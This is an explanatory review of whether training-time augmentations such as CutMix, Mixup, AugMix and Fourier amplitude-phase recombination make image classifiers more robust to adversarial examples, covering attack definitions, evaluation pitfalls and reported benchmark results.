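# Data augmentation as a defence against adversarial examples: AugMix, CutMix and Fourier or DCT augmentation

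## Adversarial examples, how robustness is measured, and the frequencies in an image

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". An attacker can often get a different label by changing the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Data augmentation is an older practice in which engineers crop, flip, recolour or blend their training pictures so that the network learns from more variety than they collected. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. AugMix blends several distorted versions of one picture. Fourier and DCT augmentation rewrite a picture as a sum of waves and alter the waves. Their inventors mostly wanted better accuracy on ordinary or degraded pictures. Researchers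 disagree on whether these methods also make a classifier harder to fool, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured it.

### The attacker's problem and the attacker's budget

Croce and Hein (2020) give the standard definition of an adversarial example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a classifier f correctly labels a picture x as y, an attacker may replace x with any picture that has pixel values between 0 and 1 and lies within a distance ε of x. Any of these pictures that f gives a label other than y is an adversarial example. The set of permitted pictures is the threat model, and ε is the perturbation budget.

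A label either flips or does not, which gives the attacker no slope to climb, so attackers work with the loss instead. The loss L is the number that training pushes down, and it is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker's problem then becomes a constrained maximisation over the change δ:

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

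Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The usual L-infinity limit there is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each stored brightness value by up to eight of its 255 steps. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 values, so changing every one by the full amount produces a change with an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The common L2 limit for the same pictures is only 0.5, roughly 128/255, but it still allows some changes that the L-infinity limit forbids. An L2 attacker can change a single value by about 128 steps, though a change spread evenly over all the values can move each by little more than two. A robustness figure can therefore be interpreted only if the norm and ε are known.

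Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 that had 89.24% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because another attack within the same budget may succeed on pictures where the tested attack failed. The weaker the tested attack, the looser the bound.

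### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value (how fast the loss would rise if that value rose), keeps only the sign, and moves every value by ε in that direction:

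x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights. FGSM is based on the assumption that the network is roughly linear. If a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m, then changing every input by ε, each with the right sign, shifts the unit's output by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size, although each pixel value changes by only about 3% of its range. For a truly linear model, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with a budget of 0.25 to a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

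A deep network is only roughly linear, so the slope at x may no longer hold at a distance ε. FGSM's single step can then land on an input that the network still classifies correctly, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the permitted set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best attack.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

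xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one defended CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with both methods. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, so the choice of attack changed its measured robustness by about ten points.

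Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture holds up less well on networks that other people built. Croce and Hein point out that PGD uses a fixed step size and doesn't adapt to the number of steps left or to whether the loss is rising. The usual loss can also make PGD fail. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant changes no labels, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them.

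AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's remedy, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If the loss has not risen enough, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far. The second runs the same procedure with a different loss, which divides the gap between two class scores by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it. This attack targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the picture into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and keeps those that help. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

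They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% under the improved PGD alone but 40.22% under the full set of attacks. On another model, FAB failed on every image while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%, so a tester using only FAB would have declared the model immune. In later work, one of the models that Brooks and colleagues trained scored 49.26% against the improved PGD and 0.13% against AutoAttack.

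AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. It is the same for every defence, so a designer can unintentionally build a defence that it tests poorly. Classifiers with a random component already needed a modified version, which averages the gradient over 20 runs. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *RobustBench* (2020), the public leaderboard built on it, invites adaptive attacks (attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence) where AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness. Most of the field still uses the leaderboard to compare defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at L-infinity 8/255 and 20 at L2 0.5.

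*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the opposite objection, that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This matters for a system that screens its inputs with a detector, at least until the attacker learns about the detector, but it has little bearing on whether the classifier's own decisions are stable.

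### What the attacker knows

FGSM, PGD and three of AutoAttack's four parts are white-box attacks, which need the network's gradients and therefore its weights. Black-box attacks work without the weights. The attacker may be able to send images to the network and read its output scores, as Square Attack does. Alternatively, the attacker can build a substitute network, compute adversarial examples on it, and send them to the target in the hope that they transfer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability separately in its taxonomy of attacks.

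Attacks can differ greatly in strength. Mądry and colleagues' defended network kept 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD that used the network's own gradients, and 64.2% against examples computed on an independently trained copy. Against examples from a copy trained only on ordinary pictures, it kept 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, so testing with those examples alone would have made the network look almost fully robust.

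Occasionally, transferred examples cause more errors than examples computed from the network's own gradients, which shows that the direct attack did not find the most damaging perturbations within the perturbation budget. For example, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained to resist FGSM made 17.9% errors on FGSM examples computed from its own gradients but 19.6% on examples transferred from an undefended network.

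### Adversarial training, and why common corruptions are a different matter

The defence in those experiments was adversarial training: training on adversarial examples that the trainer computes afresh against the current state of the network. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the pictures the attacker produces. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs a few steps of PGD on each, updates the weights using the altered pictures, and repeats.

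The inner attack has to be strong. When they trained with FGSM examples at a large budget, the network fitted the narrow set of pictures FGSM produces and showed no resistance to PGD. The method also lowers clean accuracy. Their larger network reached 95.2% with ordinary training but 87.3% with adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, describe the further problem of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures falls late in training while it still rises on training pictures. They use weight averaging, which means testing a running average of the weights instead of the latest ones.

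A separate line of research asks how classifiers cope with damage that nobody chose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the test that most of this work uses, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions, among them noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. For each corruption they add up a classifier's errors over the five severities and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early network; the average over all 15 is the mean corruption error, where lower is better. They set the two kinds of robustness side by side:

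corruption robustness = E over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

P is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right, and b is the budget. As written, the second line uses one δ for all pictures, whereas the attacks above are harsher because they choose a new δ for each. The first quantity is an average and the second is a minimum, so they can differ by almost any amount. Suppose that for every test picture, a classifier fails on one in a thousand of the permitted changes. It scores 99.9% if the changes are chosen at random, but zero if they are chosen by an attacker who can find the ones that cause failure.

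A good worst-case score also doesn't guarantee a good average score. Fog can shift pixel values far beyond 8/255, so a classifier that withstood every change within that limit might still fail in fog. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can be robust to random noise but still vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence gave substantial robustness to common perturbations even though attackers had already bypassed it. A gain on ImageNet-C, which AugMix was designed to achieve, is therefore not by itself evidence of a gain against an attacker.

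### A picture as a sum of waves

Much of the argument about augmentation concerns frequencies. The two-dimensional Fourier transform takes a picture of M by N pixels and works out how much of each wave pattern it contains. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, write it as

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

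where u and v count the waves that fit down and across the picture. Each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size is the amplitude, the strength of that wave, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the crests fall. A second formula of nearly the same shape turns the waves back into the picture without loss.

A row of four pixels with values 4, 2, 0, 2 shows how the transform works. For v = 0 every multiplier is 1, so F(0) = 8, the total brightness. For v = 1 the multipliers are 1, −i, −1 and i, which gives 4 − 2i − 0 + 2i = 4. For v = 2 they are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which gives 0. (F(3) mirrors F(1), as it must for real pixel values, so v = 2 is the fastest wave that four pixels can hold.) The row is therefore a flat level of 2 plus one slow wave. Shifting the row one pixel to the right gives 2, 4, 2, 0 and changes F(1) to −4i. The amplitude is still 4, and only the phase changes, by a quarter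 of a circle.

Adding 1, −1, 1, −1 to the original row gives 5, 1, 1, 1. F(2) rises from 0 to 4 and the other coefficients stay the same. The whole perturbation is in the highest frequency, so setting F(2) to zero restores the row exactly. If the attacker adds −1, 0, 1, 0 instead, F(1) falls from 4 to 2. This perturbation is in the same frequency as the picture, so no filter can remove it and keep the picture.

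Researchers group the waves into bands by their distance from zero frequency. Low bands carry broad shapes and shading, while high bands carry fine detail. The boundaries between bands vary from paper to paper. A band-limited attack restricts its perturbation to a chosen band.

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, does the same job with cosines alone. For a row of N pixels its simplest form is

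X(k) = Σₙ x(n) · cos(πk(2n + 1)/2N)

The DCT turns the row 4, 2, 0, 2 into the coefficients 8, 2.61, 2.83 and −1.08, which are signed numbers with no separate phase. Because k counts half-waves across the row, the single Fourier wave spreads over three coefficients. For a full image, the DCT runs along the rows and then the columns. JPEG compression uses the DCT on blocks of 8×8 pixels.

### Changing the training pictures and filtering the test pictures

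One possible defence is to filter out an image's higher frequencies before the classifier sees it. Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples for ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, removed all frequencies above a cutoff, and measured accuracy as they raised the cutoff. Accuracy rose to around 40%, then fell to 0% as more of the higher frequencies were restored. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, the decline began at low and middle frequencies, so the harmful part of a perturbation can lie in different frequency bands for different classifiers. Chen and colleagues also made their adversarial examples without taking the filter into account. An attacker who knew of the filter could put the whole change below the cutoff, like the second change to the row of four pixels.

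Training augmentation alters the pictures that the network learns from, but not the pictures it is tested on. Rebuffi and colleagues' baseline, for instance, pads each training picture by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32 by 32 window, but does neither once the network is in use. Because the attacker's picture reaches the network unaltered, any protection augmentation gives has to be in the weights.

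Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early test of whether random changes to training images make a network robust to adversarial examples. Their undefended handwritten-digit network had an 89.4% error rate on FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25. They trained one network on images with +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel, and another with random noise anywhere in that range, so the noise had the same maximum size as the attack. These networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, whereas training on FGSM examples reduced the rate to 17.9%. Their explanation is that independent random changes mostly cancel when a unit adds them up, while the attacker's changes all shift the sum in the same direction, so the noisy images were hardly more difficult than the clean ones. Pasted patches and rescaled waves have a structure that independent noise lacks, so this argument does not establish whether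 they would help.

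## The case that mixing images, as CutMix and AugMix do, makes a classifier harder to attack

Adding independent noise to a training picture makes it barely harder to classify. Pasting part of a truck over part of a frog makes it much harder, and CutMix also changes the label the network has to predict. The researchers who proposed the mixing methods expected this training to help against attackers while using much less computation than adversarial training. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) note in *AugMix* that adversarial training tends to take about ten times as long as ordinary training. Mixing pictures adds almost no computing time, and it usually raises clean accuracy instead of lowering it.

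### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup, the older method, blends two whole training pictures. The trainer takes pictures x_A and x_B with labels y_A and y_B, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and computes

x̃ = λ·x_A + (1 − λ)·x_B

ỹ = λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B

A label here is a list with one number per class, 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, so ỹ divides the 1 between two classes. The weight comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With a smaller α, most values are near 0 or 1, so most blends look like one of the two originals.

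In CutMix, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, kept the rule for the label and replaced the blend with a cut:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

M is a mask that is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The trainer draws λ from Beta(1, 1) and centres the rectangle at a random point. The rectangle is W√(1 − λ) wide and H√(1 − λ) high, where W and H are the picture's width and height, so it covers a share 1 − λ of the picture. The pixels from the same place in x_B fill it.

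With λ = 0.75, CutMix pastes a 16 by 16 patch from a picture of a truck onto a 32 by 32 picture of a frog, because the patch's sides are √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 times as long as the picture's. The patch covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, so the new label is 75% frog and 25% truck. If the patch's centre is four pixels from the left edge, part of the patch falls outside the picture. The program then trims the patch to 12 by 16 pixels and recomputes the label from the pasted area, which lowers the truck's share to 18.75%.

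The network then trains with its usual loss, which for the uncut patch is −0.75·ln p(frog) − 0.25·ln p(truck). This is lowest when the network gives the frog a probability of 0.75 and the truck 0.25, so complete certainty about either class raises the loss. Dividing the label matters a good deal for accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, CutMix cut the error of a large network from 16.45% to 14.47%. When Yun and colleagues instead gave the whole label to whichever picture filled more of the area, the error was 15.89%.

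### The FGSM test behind the claim

Yun and colleagues attacked four versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used white-box FGSM with a budget of 8/255. One version was trained with Cutout, an earlier method that blanks out a square of each training picture and leaves the label unchanged.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 |
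|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 8.2% |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 11.5% |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 24.4% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 31.0% |

Under this attack, a classifier trained with CutMix was almost four times as accurate as one trained ordinarily. The 22.8-point gap is ten times the gap in clean accuracy. Yun and colleagues concluded that CutMix "significantly improves the robustness to adversarial attacks".

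Their general explanation is that augmentation shows the network samples it would not otherwise see. New samples alone can't be enough, because the noisy pictures that Goodfellow and colleagues used were also new to the network and gave almost no protection. A more specific explanation is that CutMix is designed to make the network learn from more of the object, since the patch often hides the most telling part, such as a dog's head. An attacker would then have to spoil evidence from all over the picture.

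Another of their experiments, in which they blacked out either the centre or the border of the test pictures, makes this explanation less likely. Cutout and CutMix both reduced the resulting errors substantially, while Mixup helped only a little. Under FGSM, however, Cutout gained 3.3 points over ordinary training and Mixup gained 16.2. A network can evidently classify partly hidden pictures well and still fail under attack. Mixup and CutMix both use a second picture and a divided label, which Cutout does not, and most of the gain probably comes from one or both of these.

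Because FGSM takes only one step, the table can't show whether CutMix removed adversarial examples or whether training on mixed labels only changed the shape of the loss surface so that the step misses them. Testing with a stronger attack such as PGD can distinguish the two cases.

### Choosing the patch with more care

CutMix chooses its patch at random, so it may copy only a piece of lawn from a picture of a cat. The mixed label still counts that patch as cat, and the network learns to associate lawns with cats. *SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) therefore cuts the patch around the highest point of a saliency map, which estimates which pixels would draw a person's eye. A ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet, with the settings that Yun and colleagues had used, kept 32.96% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 31.0% for CutMix.

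SaliencyMix does not state the perturbation budget for its test. It was probably 8/255, because the figures for ordinary training, Cutout, Mixup and CutMix are identical to those of Yun and colleagues. For the same reason, SaliencyMix does not independently replicate the CutMix result. The improvement of 1.96 points is well beyond the sampling error of about 0.2 points for 50,000 test pictures, but a second training run with the same method might differ by more than that.

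The most recent test comes from Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*. Their method takes salient patches from a picture, blends in 20% of a fractal pattern (one that repeats at smaller scales), rotates the salient parts and blurs the rest. It then enlarges the patches to full size and mixes them back into the same picture, keeping the original label. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100 and measured its error under FGSM. The error was 88.24% with CutMix, 80.52% with PuzzleMix (which uses saliency to arrange the parts of two pictures), 75.66% with AdAutoMix (which learns how to mix) and 72.52% with S²-FracMix. The gap between CutMix and S²-FracMix was 15.72 points, although their clean accuracies differed by only 3.3 points.

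These numbers support the idea that the design of the mixing matters. They don't show how much CutMix itself helps, because the comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, and Islam and colleagues don't state the attack budget. The result also can't be attributed to the fractal patches alone, because the full method switches at random between those patches, Mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix, which shrinks one whole picture and pastes it into another. The clean accuracy reported beside the FGSM result, 82.74%, is for the full method.

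### Why mixing might flatten the loss

There is also a mathematical argument for Mixup, from *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020). According to *Survey* (Naveed, Anwar and colleagues, 2021), Mixup penalises the network's gradients with respect to its input and minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a network with two classes and a single score f(x), whose sign decides the class.

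When mixup blends a share λ of picture A with a share 1 − λ of picture B, the loss is λ times the loss for A's label plus 1 − λ times the loss for B's label. Each picture is equally likely to be A or B, so the average loss stays the same if the trainer uses only A's label and draws large values of λ more often. If λ was originally uniform, its new average is 2/3. Mixup is therefore equivalent to keeping each picture's label and moving the picture, on average, a third of the way towards another random picture.

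Call this move δ = (1 − λ)(x_B − x_A). A Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near x_A by its slope and curvature, gives

average loss ≈ L(x_A) + ∇L · E[δ] + ½·E[δᵀHδ]

∇L is the gradient that FGSM uses, and H is the table of second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes from place to place. Most image networks consist of linear pieces, so the score has no curvature within a piece and the last term becomes

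½·p(1 − p)·E[(∇f · δ)²]

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This is the gradient penalty. Training can lower it by making the score change more slowly on the way from one picture to another, or by making the network more certain.

The link to attacks comes from the slope term. Subtract the average picture from every picture, so that x_B averages to zero, and the slope term becomes −⅓·∇L · x_A. If the network classifies x_A correctly and has no constant terms in its layers, this equals ⅓·‖∇L‖·‖x_A‖·|cos φ|, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the picture. An attacker with a small L2 budget ε can raise the loss by about ε·‖∇L‖. The two amounts are equal when

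ε = ⅓·‖x_A‖·|cos φ|

At that budget, Mixup's curvature term is also at least as large as the attack's. To this order of approximation, the Mixup loss is therefore never lower than the loss under an L2 attack of size ε, so a low Mixup loss means the loss under that attack is also low.

The guarantee covers only small attacks. For a linear classifier without constant terms, ‖x_A‖·|cos φ| is exactly the distance from the picture to the boundary between the classes. An attack of size ε covers a third of that distance, so it can't change the label. To protect against larger attacks, training would have to move the boundary away from the pictures, and the bound doesn't ensure that it does.

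The approximation may also be poor at the distances involved, because it relies on the slope and curvature of the loss at the starting point. If two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures each have a length of 12 after the average has been subtracted, they lie about 17 apart, and Mixup moves one of them nearly 6 on average, compared with the usual L2 attack budget of 0.5. The FGSM test on ImageNet doesn't fit the assumption of a small attack either, since changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12. Finally, the bound applies to the training pictures, not to the test pictures an attacker chooses.

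Park and colleagues extended the analysis to CutMix in 2022. The two methods differ in the curvature term, which multiplies the gradient at one pixel by the gradient at another. Mixup moves all the pixels by the same fraction, so every pair gets the same factor. CutMix changes two pixels together only when it replaces both, which happens more often for neighbours than for distant pixels. Its penalty therefore falls mostly on gradients that reinforce each other within a small area. The small-change approximation is even more doubtful for CutMix, because it replaces the affected pixels completely.

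Islam and colleagues apply the same expansion to their fractal patches. They assume that the fractal patterns average to zero and that rotating and blurring leave the label correct. The slope term for the fractals then vanishes, and what remains is

average loss ≈ loss on the rotated and blurred picture + (w²/6)·tr(HΣ)

where w is the fractal's share of the blend, Σ describes how the fractal patterns vary inside the salient regions, and tr(HΣ) adds up the curvature of the loss along those patterns. They predicted from this that the method would help more with damaged and attacked pictures than with clean ones. The results agree: compared with AdAutoMix, accuracy rose by 1.19 points on clean pictures and 2.40 on corrupted ones, and FGSM error fell by 3.14.

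That agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because any random change that averages to zero produces a penalty of this form, including the independent noise that barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' network. Protection depends on whether the random changes cover the directions an attacker would choose, and the formula does not show whether they do.

### AugMix and its consistency loss

AugMix blends several distorted copies of one picture rather than combining different pictures, so the label stays the same. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted varied training pictures, but a long series of distortions soon makes a picture unrecognisable. Averaging the results of several short series keeps the picture close to the original.

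The program runs three chains in parallel. For each chain it draws one, two or three operations at random and applies them in turn. The list includes rotating, shearing and shifting the picture, as well as posterising it, which reduces the number of brightness levels. The program then draws three weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1, and forms the weighted sum

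x_aug = w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x)

Finally, it draws m from a Beta distribution and mixes the original back in:

x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug

Both distributions have α = 1 by default, so all combinations of weights are equally likely. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the three chains change it to 120, 80 and 150, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 114. With m = 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 114 = 108.4.

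The other half of the method is a change to the loss. The program makes two AugMix versions of each picture and runs all three pictures through the network, which gives three lists of class probabilities: p_orig, p₁ and p₂. With M now standing for the average of these lists, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS = ⅓·( KL[p_orig‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M] )

KL[p‖M] is the sum over classes of p·ln(p/M), which measures how far p is from M. The full training loss is

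L(p_orig, y) + c·JS

where c is a fixed weight. If the network gives the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for the three pictures, the average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.068. It falls to zero when the three lists agree.

Hendrycks and colleagues added the consistency loss to produce "smoother neural network responses", and this smoothness is why AugMix might make a classifier more robust to adversarial attack. For small distortions, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the output, so the loss penalises steep slopes, much as Mixup's curvature term does. But it does so only along the directions in which rotation, shearing and the other operations move an image, and an attacker who follows the gradient can choose another direction.

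### What the AugMix experiments measured

AugMix was built to make classifiers robust to image corruptions, and it did this very well. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions as ImageNet-C. The average error was 29.0% with ordinary training and 12.5% with AugMix. When they added the parts of the method one at a time for one of the networks, error fell from 26.9% to 17.0% with a single random chain per picture, to 13.1% with mixed chains, and to 11.2% with the consistency loss. On ImageNet, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

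AugMix also made predictions more stable on short videos in which a picture gradually changes, for example by getting brighter. On the CIFAR-10 videos, the predicted class changed between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time with ordinary training, 2.2% with adversarial training and 1.6% with AugMix. AugMix also improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right, reducing the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 23.0% to 8.5%.

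None of these experiments tested adversarial attacks. They included adversarially trained networks only for comparison on corrupted pictures, where those networks had an average error of 27.2%, more than twice that of AugMix. CutMix had an error of 30.3% on the same pictures, slightly worse than ordinary training, although it had the best result of the four networks in the FGSM test on ImageNet. The same methods can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test.

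Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, came closer to testing AugMix against an adversary. They added a single wave pattern to every CIFAR-10 test picture, measured the error, and repeated this for every wave that a 32 by 32 picture can hold. The average error over all the waves measures the effect of choosing one at random. An attacker could reach the highest error without any gradients, by trying each wave and keeping the most damaging one. At a strength of 1 (the L2 length of the wave in each colour channel), AugMix lowered the average error from 24% with ordinary training to 12%, and the highest error from 83% to 38%.

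This is a real gain against a simple attacker, but it shrinks quickly as the waves get stronger. At a strength of 2, the worst wave caused 83% errors with AugMix and 88% with ordinary training, although the average wave caused only 28% with AugMix, compared with 46%. The attacker is also very limited, because it must choose one of a few hundred waves and use it on every picture. A wave of strength 1 in all three channels has an L2 length of about 1.73, almost the same as an FGSM change of 8/255 on a picture of this size, but FGSM computes a separate change for each picture.

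Islam and colleagues compared AugMix with other mixing methods on adversarial examples, following the evaluation protocol of PixMix, an augmentation that blends fractals into the whole picture. The error was 97.4% for Mixup, 97.0% for CutMix, 95.6% for AugMix, 92.9% for PixMix and 89.2% for S²-FracMix. AugMix did better than CutMix, but the AugMix network still classified just 4.4% of the adversarial examples correctly.

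## The case that varying an image's frequencies in training makes a classifier harder to attack

Frequency augmentation targets the features of a picture that an attacker can change most easily, which CutMix and AugMix do not single out. Convolutional networks rely on fine detail and on the amplitudes of a picture's frequency components. People barely notice either, and a small perturbation can change both. If training makes these cues useless for predicting the label, the network should learn to use shapes, as people do, and an attacker should need a much larger change to fool it.

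### Why fine detail is a weak point

Natural pictures have most of their energy (the sum of the squared amplitudes of their waves) at low frequencies, but *HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023) argues that convolutional networks make heavy use of the high ones. It cites earlier work in which networks trained on only the high frequencies of pictures were more accurate than networks trained on only the low ones, even though the high-frequency versions look like random noise to a person.

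A rough calculation shows why a network that bases its decision on an image's high frequencies is much easier to fool than one that uses the low frequencies, given the same attack budget. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 length of 12 after the average picture has been subtracted, and 1% of its energy is in the high band. Length is the square root of energy, so the high band has a length of 1.2 and the low band a length of 11.9. With the usual L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change the high band by 42% of its length but the low band by only 4%.

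Attackers don't necessarily need to alter an image's high frequencies. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier study in which low-frequency perturbations fooled the leading defended networks nearly as often as undefended ones. Making a network less dependent on fine detail therefore protects it against high-frequency attacks but may leave it vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

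### Evidence that networks rely on amplitude

Chen, Peng and colleagues attribute classifiers' vulnerability more to amplitude than to fine detail itself. They took a photograph of a revolver, kept the phase of every wave, and replaced the amplitudes with those of a photograph of a jigsaw puzzle. A person still sees a revolver in the result, but their network labelled it a jigsaw puzzle. When they swapped amplitudes between pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, the network's labels swapped too.

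Photographs of house numbers belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but the network confidently assigned each example to one of them. After the swap, the labels again followed the amplitudes. These are selected examples, so they show that amplitude can determine the label, but not how often it does.

Chen, Peng and colleagues split the amplitudes and phases of CIFAR-10 pictures into low, middle and high bands, rebuilt the pictures from different combinations of these bands, and trained a ResNet-18 on each combination. Accuracy varied more when they removed parts of the amplitude than when they removed parts of the phase. Because each network learned from the altered pictures, the experiment measures how much a network can learn from amplitude, which may differ from how much a network trained on unaltered pictures uses it.

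They also added faint noise to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and plotted the high-frequency amplitudes of the clean and noisy versions on a two-dimensional map. The two sets formed separate groups, although a person could not see the noise. They concluded that ordinary training makes a network depend on amplitude, which small disturbances change easily, when it should depend on phase, which determines where edges and outlines fall.

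### Amplitude-Phase Recombination

Their augmentation, Amplitude-Phase Recombination or APR, makes amplitude an unreliable guide to the label. Write A(x) for the amplitudes of a picture and P(x) for its phases. The version for pairs of pictures, APR-P, builds a new training picture from x_i and x_j:

x̃ = IDFT( A(x_j) ⊗ e^(i·P(x_i)) ), with label y_i

IDFT is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into a picture, and ⊗ means multiplication wave by wave. CutMix gives the new picture a mix of the two original pictures' labels, but APR-P uses only the label of the picture that supplied the phase.

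For example, suppose x_i is a row of four pixels with values 7, 3, 1, 3 and x_j is a row with values 4, 2, 6, 2. The first three Fourier coefficients are 14, 6 and 2 for x_i, and 14, −2 and 6 for x_j (the fourth equals the second in both rows). All the phases of x_i are zero, so combining them with the amplitudes of x_j gives the coefficients 14, 2 and 6, and the inverse transform turns these into the row 6, 2, 4, 2. The first pixel is still the brightest, as in x_i, but the row now alternates between light and dark as strongly as x_j does.

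APR-S applies the same swap to two altered copies of one picture:

x̃ = IDFT( A(S̃(x)) ⊗ e^(i·P(S(x))) ), with label y

S and S̃ are two random series of AugMix operations, such as rotating and posterising. Both copies show the same object, so the new picture looks much more natural than one from APR-P. A trainer can also combine the two methods.

AugMix cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%. Without a consistency loss, APR-P reached 19.7%, APR-S 12.2% and the two together 10.0%. Chen, Peng and colleagues also trained one network to predict the labels of both the phase picture and the amplitude picture. Its accuracy on corrupted pictures rose as they gave the phase label more weight, which fits their explanation.

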